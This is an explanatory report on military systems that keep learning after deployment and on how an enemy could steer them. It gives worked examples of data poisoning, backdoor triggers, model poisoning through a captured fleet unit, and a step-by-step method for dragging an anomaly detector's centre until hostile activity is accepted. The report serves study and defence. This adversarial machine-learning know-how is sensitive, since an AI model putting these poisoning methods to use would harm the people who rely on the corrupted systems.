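# Online learning in fielded military systems and how enemies could manipulate it

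## What does it mean for a fielded system to keep learning?

Online learning is a form of machine learning in which a system keeps updating itself from data that arrives while it is in use. In the more familiar procedure, engineers train a model (a mathematical function that turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label), test it, and release it with no further learning. Armed forces have reason to want systems that keep learning, because conditions in a war change quickly and the engineers may be far away. They also have a particular reason for caution, since an opponent supplies part of the data. Legal writers call this in situ learning and discuss it mostly in connection with weapons reviews, the legal assessments that states make of new weapons.

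A roadside sensor records passing vehicles with a camera and a heat detector, and a model classifies each one as military or civilian and alerts an operator to the military ones. Engineers trained and tested the model in summer. Then snow covers the ground, and the enemy begins to move troops in ordinary lorries, so the vehicles the sensor records no longer resemble those in the training data. Such change over time is called drift, and in this example both the weather and the enemy cause it.

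Suppose first that the model is frozen. Its parameters, the internal numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, stay as they were at release, and so does any memory it stores. The same recording produces the same output in January as in July. Errors will probably increase when it snows and stay high until someone replaces the model. But the engineers' test results still describe the model on the mast, even if the road no longer looks as it did during testing.

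Under periodic retraining, the unit sends its recordings back to base. Engineers there label them, train a new version of the model, test it and send it out, perhaps weeks later. Between releases, the sensor's model stays frozen. The enemy's behaviour still influences the model, since the recordings show enemy vehicles, but only after people have labelled the recordings and tested the new version.

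With online learning, the sensor adjusts its own parameters at the roadside after every vehicle or small batch, and it may have adapted to the snow within a day. The model on the mast is then no longer the one the engineers tested. *Machine learning principles*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns that a retrained model may give quite different results, "particularly on the edges of the old model's competence", and advises owners to treat it as a new model. A team that retrains every few weeks can do this, but applying the advice literally to a sensor that updates after each vehicle on a busy road would mean hundreds of new models a day.

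Many possible designs fall between continuous learning and periodic retraining. A sensor can compute an update but hold it back until a check, known as an update gate, accepts it. The slower and stricter the gate, the closer the design comes to periodic retraining. The main things to find out about any particular system are how quickly new data can change its behaviour and what checks must be passed first.

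### The basic update rule

The textbook way to learn from one new example is a single line of arithmetic:

new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient of the error on the newest example

The error measures how far the model's output was from the right answer. In a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes ordinary training as optimising the model to minimise a "loss function", the technical name for such a measure. The gradient lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the error would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Subtracting the gradient therefore moves every parameter in the direction that lowers the error, and the learning rate sets the size of the step.

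A simplified version of the road sensor illustrates the rule. It measures engine heat and area of glass, and multiplies each by a parameter called a weight. The weight for heat is 1, because hot engines suggest military vehicles, and the weight for glass is −1, because large windows suggest civilian ones. The sensor adds the results to get a score, and a standard formula, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns the score into a probability that the vehicle is military. A civilian lorry with a hot engine drives past, with heat 2 and glass 1. Its score is 2 − 1 = 1, which gives a probability of 73%. The operator marks the lorry as civilian, so the correct probability was 0.

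The gradient for each weight in this type of model is (probability − right answer) × measurement. The gradient is 0.73 × 2 = 1.46 for heat and 0.73 × 1 = 0.73 for glass. With a learning rate of 0.1, the heat weight falls from 1 to 0.85 and the glass weight from −1 to −1.07. With a learning rate of 1, they fall to −0.46 and −1.73.

| Probability of "military" | The civilian lorry (heat 2, glass 1) | An armoured vehicle (heat 3, no glass) |
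|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 73% | 95% |
| After one update, learning rate 0.1 | 65% | 93% |
| After one update, learning rate 1 | 7% | 20% |

The right-hand column shows that the update changed the output for armoured vehicles even though it used no data from one, because lorries and armoured vehicles share the heat weight. A real neural network has far more weights and shares them in less obvious ways, but training it on one kind of vehicle can also change its output for others. The table also shows that a high learning rate lets the sensor adapt quickly to a changed road but lets a single lorry do a great deal of damage.

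The rule needs a correct answer to compare with the model's output, and at the roadside that answer is often hard to get. An operator may correct the sensor's output, a second sensor may supply the label, or a patrol may later report what the vehicle was. Some designs instead treat the model's own confident outputs as correct, so a confident mistake becomes a training example.

### Learning without changing the weights

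A system can keep learning while every weight in its network stays fixed. The NCSC's *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022), an earlier edition of the British guidance, gives the example of a k-nearest-neighbour model. This kind of model stores labelled examples and classifies a new vehicle by finding the few that resemble it most and taking their majority label. It has no gradient or learning rate, but adding a vehicle to the store can change how the model classifies later vehicles that look like the new one.

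A threshold can change as well. Suppose the road sensor raises an alert above a probability of 80%, and its software automatically adjusts that threshold to keep alerts to about ten a day. A week of heavy traffic with high scores will raise the threshold, so a vehicle that would have set off an alert on Monday passes without one on Friday. Or the sensor may feed a language model that uses a database of past sightings to write summaries for a headquarters. Even if the model itself never changes, its summaries still depend on what drove past last month if each sighting is added to the database.

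A system is frozen only if its stored memory is fixed as well as its parameters, so a supplier's assurance that the weights do not change is not enough to show that the system has stopped learning. The NCSC counts a system as learning whenever data collected during operation affects a model's behaviour, and notes that such learning "is not always obvious". Read strictly, this definition includes periodic retraining, which is sensible for a security adviser but too coarse for a discussion of when changes take effect. It may also include things that few engineers would call learning, such as a tracker storing a lorry's position from a second ago so that it can follow the lorry round a bend. Unlike a system that keeps learning, the tracker discards this data when it stops following the lorry, and handles the next one as it would have anyway.

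### Continual learning, test-time adaptation and fleet learning

The NCSC treats "continual learning" as another name for online learning. Researchers often use the term more narrowly, to mean learning a succession of tasks or conditions without losing the earlier ones, and that sense is more useful here. A road sensor that adapts to snow and then fails in the spring thaw has learned online, but it has not learned continually in the narrower sense. The NCSC describes the same failure when it warns that retraining can cause a model to "forget" old and possibly correct behaviour.

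Test-time adaptation is a lighter form of learning, in which the system makes small automatic adjustments to suit the unlabelled inputs it is processing. When snow falls, the road sensor might re-estimate the average brightness and contrast of its images and rescale each new image to match, without anyone identifying the vehicles for it. The adjustments often change only a small part of the model, and a designer can have the system discard them at the end of each day. While the adjustments last, though, recent inputs affect how the system handles the next one.

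Fleet learning concerns how widely a change learned by one system spreads to the others. If two hundred road sensors each learn alone, they drift apart as each adapts to its own road, and the NCSC advises owners to consider whether they want every instance behaving slightly differently. If the sensors pool what they learn, a change on one road affects all of them. They can pool raw recordings or use federated learning, which NIST defines as many clients jointly training one model by sending their updates to a server that combines them. Pooling need not be continuous, so two hundred sensors whose recordings feed a monthly retraining at base are also a learning fleet, even though each is frozen for the whole month. Pooling reduces the influence an enemy can gain by manipulating traffic on one road, but any effect that survives the averaging reaches every sensor.

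### Poisoning, evasion and hacking

An enemy who wants to get an armoured vehicle past the road sensor has at least three ways to go about it.

The crew can disguise the vehicle by shrouding the exhaust and bolting on sheets of perspex that look like windows. When they drive past, the sensor classifies the vehicle as civilian. This is evasion, which means giving the model a deceptive input while it is in use. This doesn't change the model, so if the crew take the perspex off, the next pass sets off the alert. Evasion works against both frozen models and ones that keep learning.

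The enemy can instead manipulate what the sensor learns. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) describes data poisoning as an attack in which someone alters a small fraction of the training data to make the trained model serve their ends. In the toy sensor, with the cautious learning rate of 0.1, thirteen hot-engined civilian lorries in a row lower the probability for the armoured vehicle from 95% to just under 50%, provided no real armoured vehicle passes in the meantime and raises the weight again. The armoured vehicle then needs no disguise. All thirteen lorries were civilian and the operator labelled them correctly, so a search for false labels would find nothing. A more patient enemy might aim for a backdoor, a learned fault that stays hidden until a chosen trigger appears, such as a certain mark painted on the bonnet.

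The third way is to break into the computer. Someone with a stolen password logs in and overwrites the weights or switches off the alerts. NIST leaves attacks on the underlying platform to traditional cybersecurity, and a frozen model is as exposed to these attacks as any other. The poisoner with the lorries needs no password, and the camera, the operator and the update rule all work as their designers intended.

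Some attacks combine these categories. An intruder who breaks into the server at base and relabels the stored recordings uses hacking to poison the data. An enemy who captures one sensor of a learning fleet and has it send false updates to the server is doing what NIST calls model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model's parameters rather than its data. NIST finds this most prevalent in federated learning.

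Online learning also blurs NIST's distinction between poisoning, which happens during training, and evasion, which happens during deployment, after training is over. A roadside sensor that keeps learning classifies a lorry and a moment later learns from it, so a disguised vehicle that gets past today may also make the sensor more likely to miss the next one. Most work on poisoning still assumed a fixed training set in 2018, when Wang and Chaudhuri called attacks on streaming data "not well understood".

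### Learning is separate from autonomy

Public argument about military AI has mostly concerned autonomy, but autonomy and learning are independent properties, and a weapon can act alone without learning. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, defines autonomy as a machine's ability to perform an intended task without human intervention, through the interaction of its sensors and programming with the environment. A system can meet this definition even if its programming never changes.

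Weapons became autonomous well before machine learning of any kind was established in them, let alone learning in the field. Automated target recognition dates from the 1970s. In 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen listed air defence systems and some loitering weapons (munitions that circle over an area until they find a target) that could select and engage targets on their own, but described machine learning of any kind in weapons as "still experimental".

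The road sensor, by contrast, carries no weapon and makes no decisions, and it can learn continuously. If an enemy has trained it to classify armoured vehicles as civilian, the operator gets no alert and the gun crew never receives the order to fire, even though a human was in charge at every step. Human control of the trigger protects against some failures of autonomy, but it does much less against a corrupted learner, because the person relies on that learner for the facts.

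### The enemy as part of the environment

The central worry is that a system which learns from its environment in wartime learns partly from the enemy. In other learning systems, bad data is accidental, and many of the errors cancel out in a large enough sample. Errors introduced by an enemy need not cancel out, because he chooses the data. If a sensor learns from passing vehicles, for example, the enemy can decide which vehicles take which road, at what time, and with what on the roof. If he can observe how the sensor's owners respond, he can adjust. He doesn't have to change the system's goal, because the sensor still reduces its error on the examples it receives, as its designers intended, but he has chosen some of those examples.

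Computer security researchers recognized that a system's ability to learn could be a weakness before the armed forces published much on the subject, because spam filters and intrusion detectors have always learned from the people they are meant to stop. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) observed that machine learning's ability to adapt had made it a fundamental tool in computer security, but that this "adaptability is also a vulnerability".

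Myriam Abramson of the US Naval Research Laboratory wrote an early military paper on the subject, *Toward Adversarial Online Learning and the Science of Deceptive Machines*, for a November 2015 symposium on deceptive and counter-deceptive machines in Arlington, Virginia (dblp, *AAAI Fall Symposia 2015*, 2015). She also proposed a project that the laboratory ran from the 2017 to the 2020 financial year. The project's final report, *Adversarial Online Learning* (Collins and Dasgupta, 2020), describes the danger as "deceptive manipulation of data", in which an opponent alters the data that the Navy's protective algorithms learn from or classify in order to sway their outputs.

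The project did less on poisoning than its title suggests. Collins and Dasgupta planned for two kinds of attack: probing a learner for blind spots, and "machine teaching", which means poisoning its training data in as few attempts as possible. Almost all the attacks in their year-by-year results are evasion, in which the attacker doctors the inputs to a classifier, and the data were mostly email, product reviews and malicious software. They thought their defensive method might one day help with missile detection and radar, but they don't report testing it on either.

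## Which military systems learn in the field, and why?

No public source appears to confirm that any weapon in service updates itself in combat. The closest known candidates are experimental aircraft-mounted jammers that work out how to disrupt an unfamiliar radar during flight. Many other military projects with a reputation for fast learning actually rely on periodic retraining. For several systems, the published descriptions don't make clear whether they learn in the field, because a machine can respond to something new without learning from it.

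### Jammers and radars

A jammer transmits radio signals to disrupt an enemy's radar or communications. According to DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, current airborne systems identify the radar and then apply a preprogrammed countermeasure. This works less well against digital radars, which can change their signals through software, so the signals may not match any in the jammer's library.

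DARPA's Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC) programme aimed to build a jammer that devises its own response to an unknown radar in flight. The jammer isolates the radar's signal from surrounding transmissions, estimates what threat the radar poses, and creates and transmits a countermeasure. It then assesses the result from the radar's observable behaviour. For example, if a radar that was tracking the aircraft goes back to searching the sky, the jamming has probably worked. This evidence serves as feedback, as an operator's correction would, but it comes from the enemy, who could fake it.

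A sister programme, Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare (BLADE), applied the idea to radio communications. DARPA's *BLADE* page lists the programme as complete. DARPA and Lockheed Martin tested a BLADE system in the air, where it countered new communications threats "in minutes, not months", according to RF Globalnet's *Lockheed Martin Demonstrates Adaptive Communications Jamming* (2016). Shephard Media reported that BAE Systems, an ARC contractor, had demonstrated its ARC system in a closed-loop test environment and planned to test it next against the most advanced radars in the US inventory.

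ARC was meant to learn in real time what an enemy radar is doing and create a new jamming profile on the spot, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to develop advanced electronic warfare (EW)* (2016). Military & Aerospace Electronics also reported a requirement that the system store new knowledge and countermeasures for download. A jammer that reuses this stored knowledge in later engagements has learned online. Without storage, the system might not learn much, since each profile could be lost when the engagement ends. Sharing the downloads would let a whole squadron use what one jammer learned.

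The US Navy has a related project, Reactive Electronic Attack Measures (REAM), for its EA-18G Growler jamming aircraft. The U.S. Navy's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* for 2020 included money to move REAM from research to the aircraft, and according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Vadum to support EW project to counter waveform-agile enemy radar*, it was expected to reach squadrons around 2025. In February 2025 the upgrade that includes it was still in development, according to Janes' *USN's Next Generation Jammer aims to field digital-era electronic attack* (2025). The Navy describes REAM as using machine learning against unknown hostile radars, but these accounts don't make clear whether the algorithms keep training in flight. Engineers could train a model on thousands of radar signals and freeze it, and it could still choose a sensible response to a signal that was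 not in its training data. It is similarly unclear whether DroneShield's RfAI-3, which detects uncatalogued drone signals according to Military Embedded Systems' *Radio-frequency counter-drone engine detects uncataloged emissions*, keeps training in use.

The Growler's newest jamming pod, by contrast, has been used in combat, and people adapt it. When a new high-frequency threat emerged, the Navy paid its manufacturer, Raytheon, in September 2024 to develop an engineering change, Janes reported.

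Radars can adapt too. The U.S. Army's *Army fast-tracks adaptable radars for congested environments* describes how Army researchers used machine learning to model the changing interference around a radar, find a clear part of the spectrum and adjust the radar's signal to fit. The researchers were concerned with interference from commercial transmitters, but an enemy can also cause interference.

### Network defence

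Some network security software searches for the signatures of known attacks. An anomaly detector instead builds a statistical model of normal traffic and flags departures from it, so it may catch attacks that nobody has catalogued. Normal traffic changes as people install new software or take on new duties, so the model goes out of date unless someone, or the detector itself, updates it.

In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019) agree with Barreno and colleagues that adaptability makes attack-detection software vulnerable. An adversary who learns which inputs produce errors can flood the defenders with false alarms and make a dangerous attack harder to detect. The paper discusses such software in general and identifies no military network that uses it with live updates. Some military networks probably do, given how common the software is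 in civilian networks, but that is an inference.

### Target recognition retrained at speed

In March 2026 Ukraine announced a platform where allies can train drone software on Ukrainian battlefield data. According to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026), the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said the constantly updated datasets contain millions of annotated images from tens of thousands of combat flights. Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* reports that the resulting models are for use in semi-autonomous weapons. This is periodic retraining and fleet learning on a national scale. Neither outlet reports a drone that updates its own model in flight.

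The US Navy is doing something similar with Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations). Its underwater drones search for mines with sonar and cameras, and a model picks out suspicious objects. Stone (2026), in *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options to counter Iranian mines*, reported that the software company Domino Data Lab had won a contract worth up to $99.7 million to expand its part in the project. Domino's platform lets the Navy monitor the models' performance in the field, identify failures and send out corrections. Teaching the drones to recognise a new mine once took up to six months, and Domino says it now takes days.

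Each underwater drone appears to carry a model that stays frozen between corrections. Defense and Munitions describes Domino's platform as a way to "deploy and retrain" models, and ExecutiveBiz names the developers who refine them, including Northrop Grumman and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. This division of labour suggests that retraining happens away from the drones, although Stone's description of software that can "teach underwater drones" could be read to mean that they learn at sea.

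Navy SBIR's *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments* also asks companies for "adaptive" target recognition in waters cluttered with marine life. The system is only proposed, and "adaptive" could mean either that it learns live or that its model copes with varied conditions. Haase, who leads a Navy team working on such systems, says in GovCIO Media's *Navy Needs Machine Learning to 'Operate at the Wet Edge'* that the Navy would need "a fleet of models" and registries to store them. A crew could then switch to a model suited to local waters without any model learning during the mission.

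### Decision-support tools

Staff officers use another kind of software to combine sensor data and reports and to suggest targets or plans. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists the US Project Maven and Israel's Lavender as deployed, and Scale AI's Defense Llama as demonstrated. The list draws on public data from 2019 to 2024 and doesn't record which tools learn, or how.

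A tool that stores incoming reports and draws on them later can change its behaviour even if its weights stay fixed, as with the road sensor's database of sightings. Simmons-Edler and colleagues include "adaptivity", meaning changes in behaviour in response to new inputs, among the problems that rules for older weapons were not designed to handle. Their term would cover both a growing database and a model that retrains itself, but an enemy would have to attack the two in different ways.

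More such tools are coming. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has sought software to merge satellite, ship and aircraft data with intelligence reports at the Navy's operations centres, according to Defense Daily's *DIU Seeks AI/ML Tools To Help Navy Converge Data*. Hunder (2026) reported in *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* that the chief expects the advantage in war to go to whichever system has more data, understands it better and proposes solutions.

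### A robot that stores its own successes

The most detailed public design for live learning in this field comes from a company, Skylark Labs. *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI* (Singh, Pancholi and colleagues, September 2026) describes robots for work such as bomb disposal and reconnaissance. Six of its ten authors work at Skylark Labs, which also supplied the training data for the physical robots, and the others are at Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley.

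The design splits the robot's software into two parts. The larger part perceives the scene, plans the task and controls movement, and engineers freeze it before the robot leaves the laboratory. The other part is a memory of "competence capsules", each of which holds a recorded movement, the positions of the objects involved, and a code for the situation in which the movement applies. When the robot meets a similar situation, it retrieves the closest capsules and shifts or rotates the recorded movement to fit the objects in front of it. No weights change in the field, so all the online learning happens in this memory.

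Suppose a humanoid robot that has learned to lift a protective shield comes across a heavier one. It stores the experience only if the situation is slightly unfamiliar and the attempt succeeds. The software estimates unfamiliarity from the drop in the frozen model's confidence and the distance to the nearest stored situation. To determine whether the attempt succeeded, the robot uses its own sensors to check every phase of the movement against limits for such things as contact, force, grip and stability. If every phase passes, the robot saves the movement in memory as a new capsule, without a label from an operator.

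The software derives these limits from the forces and contacts it recorded during a human demonstration in the laboratory. Each new capsule inherits the checks of the capsule it came from. A vision-language model also judges whether a step achieved its purpose, but its judgment does not affect what the robot stores. Later successes strengthen a capsule, unused capsules fade, and near-duplicates merge, which keeps the memory within a fixed size.

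Singh and colleagues tested an arm, a four-legged robot, a humanoid, a quadrotor and an off-road vehicle, and report the effect of field learning in three ways:

| Average success rate | Before field learning | After field learning |
|---|---|---|
| Individual skills | 74.0% | 87.9% |
| Tasks on the five robots | 65.8% | 68.0% |
| Whole missions | 70.3% | 80.5% |

The headline gain of 13.9 percentage points is for individual skills. Tasks, which each combine two to four skills, improved by only 2.2 points. Singh and colleagues warn against multiplying skill rates to predict the other figures, since the units differ, but the gap is still puzzling. If a task took three skills that succeeded independently, improving each from 74.0% to 87.9% would raise the task's success rate from about 41% to 68%. The drone and the vehicle each had 30 scored trials in each of three runs, so a two-point gain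 on either is only about two more successes in 90 trials. The paper reports no confidence intervals for these results, and no run on each robot with memory writing switched off.

The evidence on forgetting is clearer, but it comes only from simulation, and nobody has yet retested the physical robots on old tasks after they have learned in the field. Backward transfer measures how learning a new task changes performance on earlier ones, and a negative figure means forgetting. Over five simulated environments in succession, it averaged −0.5 points for the capsule system and −11.4 for LoRA, a common method that adapts a model by training a small set of added weights. LoRA gained more in the first environment, but by the fifth it had lost 18.2 points on earlier ones. The difference makes sense because each new capsule has its own slot in memory, whereas each round of LoRA training alters weights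 that earlier tasks also use.

Singh and colleagues consider mistakes but not an enemy, in either the main text or the list of limitations. They acknowledge that the robot could store a wrong capsule and keep reusing it, and that they haven't measured how often this happens. They say a supplement proves, under stated assumptions, that a capsule affects only similar situations and that a blend of several can't exceed the largest stored action. Those bounds would also limit the damage from a hostile capsule, but the success check would do little to keep one out. The sensors can detect that the robot lifted a box, but not who left it there or why, so an enemy who arranged the scene could choose which real successes the robot stores.

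### Are weapons in service frozen?

| System | Public status | How it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Growler's mid-band jamming pod | In service | Engineering changes and software releases |
| Project AMMO mine recognition | In production | Retraining away from the drone, in days |
| Project Maven | In service | Takes in new data; model updates not public |
| Ukrainian drone models | Training platform open | Retraining on collected footage |
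| ARC and BLADE jammers | Tested; any later use not public | Live, by design |
| REAM for the Growler | In development in early 2025 | Not public |
| Skylark's robots | Under test | Live, in stored memory |
| Navy's adaptive underwater recognition | Proposed | Not specified |

Where public sources describe how a weapon in service changes, people make the changes. Janes reported that the Navy traditionally released Growler software every two years and has begun moving to smaller, more frequent releases. Feldman and colleagues explain that on warships with the Aegis combat system, officers and senior enlisted crew prepare the settings for automated behaviour before each deployment, and the captain activates them. Singh and colleagues, who work in industry, write that today's physical AI systems "largely stop learning when training ends", but they are describing robots in general and propose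 an alternative.

This evidence includes no government's assurance that its weapons do not learn. Suppliers of drones and mine-hunters compete on how fast their models improve and would have reason to advertise live learning, so the absence of announcements is fairly good evidence that those systems do not have it. In electronic warfare, the same absence is very weak evidence. In AFCEA's *Smarter AI for Electronic Warfare*, Paul Tilghman, who managed the DARPA programmes, declined to discuss schedules or testing techniques because the subject is sensitive, but predicted that the technology would be available in five to ten years. BLADE flew a decade ago, so a jammer that learns in flight could be in service today without the public knowing.

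### The case for learning in the field

The strongest argument for field learning is that the enemy can change. Tilghman compared traditional electronic warfare to a team with a fixed playbook, because specialists survey the enemy's radars and radios and then program a response to each. Digital equipment lets the enemy use signals the specialists haven't surveyed. When US troops met an unknown signal under the old approach, a response took months, according to DSIAC's *AI and Machine Learning Enable Tactical Cognitive EW for the Soldier* (2016).

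Retraining could in principle give a system new responses, so part of the case for live learning rests on how slow retraining has been. A US defence official said in Taylor (2024), *DoD using AI, machine learning to speed up improvements to uncrewed vehicles*, that operators of the Navy's Lionfish underwater drone had to remove its software, mail it to engineers and wait six months for its return. If Domino's software now does such work in days, the argument is much weaker for mine-hunting, since a new type of mine will usually still be a threat a week later. The argument still holds for jamming, because a radar can change its signal many times during a single flight.

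Faster retraining also doesn't help a machine that can't communicate with its base. Singh and colleagues describe robots that work underground or over disaster sites with little or no connection and must rely on their onboard computers. A submerged drone has much the same problem because radio hardly penetrates seawater, and in war an enemy may jam the link.

A shortage of data is another reason to learn in the field. Dangerous places are hard to record in, and armed forces classify much of what they do record, so Singh and colleagues expect a new mission to start with a handful of demonstrations. Experience in the field may be the only source of more data. But the capsule memory can change after a single event, so an enemy would need to stage very few events to manipulate it, as with a high learning rate.

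Tilghman thought electronic warfare was a good place to accept such risks. He argued that a jammer does not control a lethal weapon and can correct a bad decision almost immediately, whereas having no answer to a new radar is very dangerous. This argument is persuasive for ordinary mistakes that the jammer can detect. It is weaker when the enemy controls the evidence the jammer uses to judge its success, because the jammer may not detect its mistake and the crew relying on it may be flying towards a missile battery.

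## How can an enemy steer what a system learns?

An enemy steers a learning system by controlling part of what goes into its updates. He can stage the events it learns from, falsify its labels or feedback, or capture one unit of a fleet and use it to send false updates. He can also break into the channel that carries data and new model versions between the field and base. Staging events requires the least access, since he only has to act where the system can observe him.

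### Routes into the learning process

The thirteen hot-engined lorries that misled the road sensor were staged events. Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, describe this kind of attacker as having permission to "append" to the training data but not to "write" to it, meaning he can add new data but can't alter what is already there. Radio signals can be used in the same way. *Spectrum Data Poisoning with Adversarial Deep Learning* (2019) describes an attack on a radio that learns to predict when a channel will be free. The attacker doesn't need access to the radio itself. He transmits on the channel, which changes what the radio senses and leads it to transmit at the wrong times.

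Staged events can be genuine, as the lorries were, because the attack works through their effect on the gradient. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) describes gradient matching, in which the attacker looks for examples whose gradients closely match the gradient of his own goal. Training on these examples moves the model in nearly the same way as training on that goal directly. The lorries did this crudely when they lowered the weight the sensor gave to heat.

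An enemy can also corrupt the labels or feedback a system learns from. If an operator labels vehicles from the camera picture, a good disguise leads him to mark an armoured vehicle as civilian, and the sensor learns the wrong label. A disguise that fools one sensor can also corrupt what another learns if the second takes its labels from the first. Some systems supply their own labels. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, analysed a detector that retrains only on data it has already classified as normal. They chose this rule to keep out arbitrary data, but it also means that the data the detector accepts now affects what it accepts later.

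When a fleet's units share what they learn, an enemy who captures one unit can use it to influence the rest. Suppose two hundred road sensors send updates to a server that takes a plain average. The enemy would have to multiply a captured sensor's update by two hundred to move the shared model as far as the original update would move that sensor's own model. A limit on the size of updates might prevent this, but the enemy could also send modest false updates for a long time. These may be hard to check, because in federated learning the recordings stay on each unit.

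Finally, an intruder can alter data on its way to the people or software that learn from it. *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (2026) examines controllers that engineers design from recordings of how a machine responds to commands. An attacker who alters a recording while it is being made, sent or stored can lead the engineers to design a controller that makes the machine unstable. The attacker needs only the recorded data, not a model of the machine. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2018) notes that an attacker could also tamper with feedback, either where software matches each result to the action that produced it or where it passes the pair to the module that learns.

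How much the enemy gains from each route depends on when the system learns:

| Route | Online learning | Periodic retraining | Frozen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged events | Can change behaviour at the next update | Can change the next version, if the data pass the checks at base | Cannot change the model |
| False labels or feedback | Can change behaviour at the next update | Can change the next version, if base relies on labels from the field | Cannot change the model |
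| Captured unit in a fleet | Can affect the other units when they next share updates | Can affect all units at the next release | Cannot change the other units |
| Intrusion into the channel | Can alter data or updates in transit | Can alter stored recordings or the new version | Can only replace the model outright |

### What the enemy may want

An enemy who can use any of these routes still has to decide what to teach the system. Barreno and colleagues separate attacks on integrity, which get hostile activity classified as normal, from attacks on availability, which cause so many errors that the system becomes unusable. They also place attacks on a scale from targeted, aimed at a particular input, to indiscriminate, where almost any error serves the attacker's purpose.

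In general degradation, the enemy makes the road sensor worse at everything, perhaps by feeding it vehicles mislabelled at random. He doesn't need to know much about the model, but the owners are likely to notice and may go back to an older version.

An enemy who wants to cause one specific error, such as missing a single type of armoured vehicle, has to leave the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged, so the overall error rate may hardly change. If that type makes up 1% of traffic, a sensor that misses every one loses only one percentage point of accuracy. A backdoor is even harder to notice, because the model misses the vehicle only when it carries a trigger. It is also harder to create through online learning, since the model must learn to link the trigger to the error and then keep that link through later updates.

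The enemy may also want the system to treat harmless activity as a threat. Barreno and colleagues give the example of an intrusion detector that learns to block so many legitimate connections that its administrator has to switch it off. Operators would probably also switch off a road sensor that sent an alert for every milk lorry. The enemy could then drive past it without having taught it anything about his own vehicles.

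Barreno and colleagues also warned that gradual manipulation of an online learning system may be hard to detect.

### Dragging a detector off course

The detector treats each observation as a point in space, with one dimension for each measurement. It keeps a centre c, which represents normal activity, and accepts any point within a radius r of the centre. It raises an alarm for anything further away. After accepting a point x, it moves the centre a little towards it:

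new c = c + h × (x − c)

Here h is the learning rate. The detector ignores rejected points, so a wildly abnormal observation can't move the centre at all.

Suppose the enemy wants the detector to accept some activity that lies 6r from the original centre. He places a point exactly at the edge of the accepted region, on the side nearest that activity, and the detector classifies the point as normal. The point is at distance r, so the centre moves towards it by h·r, or 0.01r if h = 0.01. The accepted region moves with the centre, so he can place each new point at the new edge and the detector will classify it as normal too. After 500 points the centre has moved 5r, and the activity is at the edge of the accepted region, where the detector accepts it.

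*Attacking a Hypersphere Learner* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) credits Nelson (2005) and Nelson and Joseph (2006) with the first analysis of this kind of detector. Nelson and Joseph assumed that the detector averages every point it has ever accepted. If it begins with n honest points and has radius r, the first hostile point moves the centre by r/(n + 1), the second by r/(n + 2), and so on in ever smaller steps. Adding up the steps shows that moving the centre by D radii takes at least n(e^D − 1) hostile points. For D = 5, that is about 147n, so an attacker would need about 14,700 hostile points against a detector that starts with 100 honest ones.

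This slows an attack, but it slows the detector's response to legitimate changes just as much. After 14,700 points, a change in the weather would barely move it. Kloft and Laskov studied detectors that limit their memory to a fixed number of points, n, and replace old data with new. They proved that i well-placed points move the centre by i/n radii if the detector discards its current average each time, which is the same as using a learning rate of 1/n. The number of hostile points needed then rises in proportion to the distance instead of exponentially. They had hoped that discarding the stored point most similar to the new one would be safer, because it preserves variety, but in simulations the shift still grew in proportion to the number of hostile points.

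Periodic retraining limits how fast an enemy can move a detector's centre. Suppose engineers freeze the detector and retrain it each month on the data that the current version accepted. All of those points lie within r of the current centre, so their average does too, and no release can move the centre by more than r. A shift of 5r therefore takes at least five months, however many points the enemy supplies. Barreno and colleagues calculated the minimum number of points needed to attack a detector that keeps all its data and starts with no honest points. For a shift of 5r, their formula gives at least 3,125 points over six rounds of retraining, about 200 over ten rounds, and about 55 with no limit on rounds. More frequent retraining thus lets the enemy achieve the same shift with fewer points, even if the acceptance rule stays the same.

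So far the enemy has supplied all the data. On a real road, honest traffic would keep pulling the centre back. Suppose the enemy supplies a share v of the points, and the honest ones all lie at the original centre. Once the centre has moved a distance D, each hostile point pushes it forward by h·r and each honest point pulls it back by h·D. The two effects balance when v·r = (1 − v)·D, so the shift settles at:

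D = v·r/(1 − v)

| Enemy's share of the data | Where the shift settles |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11r |
| 25% | 0.33r |
| 50% | r |

The learning rate doesn't appear in this formula, so lowering it doesn't change the attack's limit, though it does slow the attack. If the enemy supplies 10% of arrivals and h = 0.01, the centre gets halfway to its limit after about 77 arrivals, about eight of them the enemy's. After that, the enemy can continue for years without moving it much further.

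At 50% the protection begins to fail, because the honest points are then at the edge of the accepted region. If the enemy supplies 60%, the centre moves past r and the detector starts rejecting honest data as abnormal, so nothing pulls the centre back. The centre reaches 5r after about 940 arrivals, of which about 565 are hostile, only slightly more than the 500 the enemy would need with no honest traffic. The detector also now raises an alarm at ordinary activity, which is another of the enemy's possible aims.

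Real honest data would be spread around the centre, so some of it would fall outside the detector's limit much earlier. The detector would first reject points on the side furthest from the enemy's goal, which pull the centre back hardest. Kloft and Laskov derive the v/(1 − v) limit by assuming that the detector accepts all honest points. They then drop that assumption and find that the limit stays nearly the same if the detector returns to a safe state whenever it rejects more than a small fraction of honest data. Without a check like this, the shift speeds up as the detector rejects honest points.

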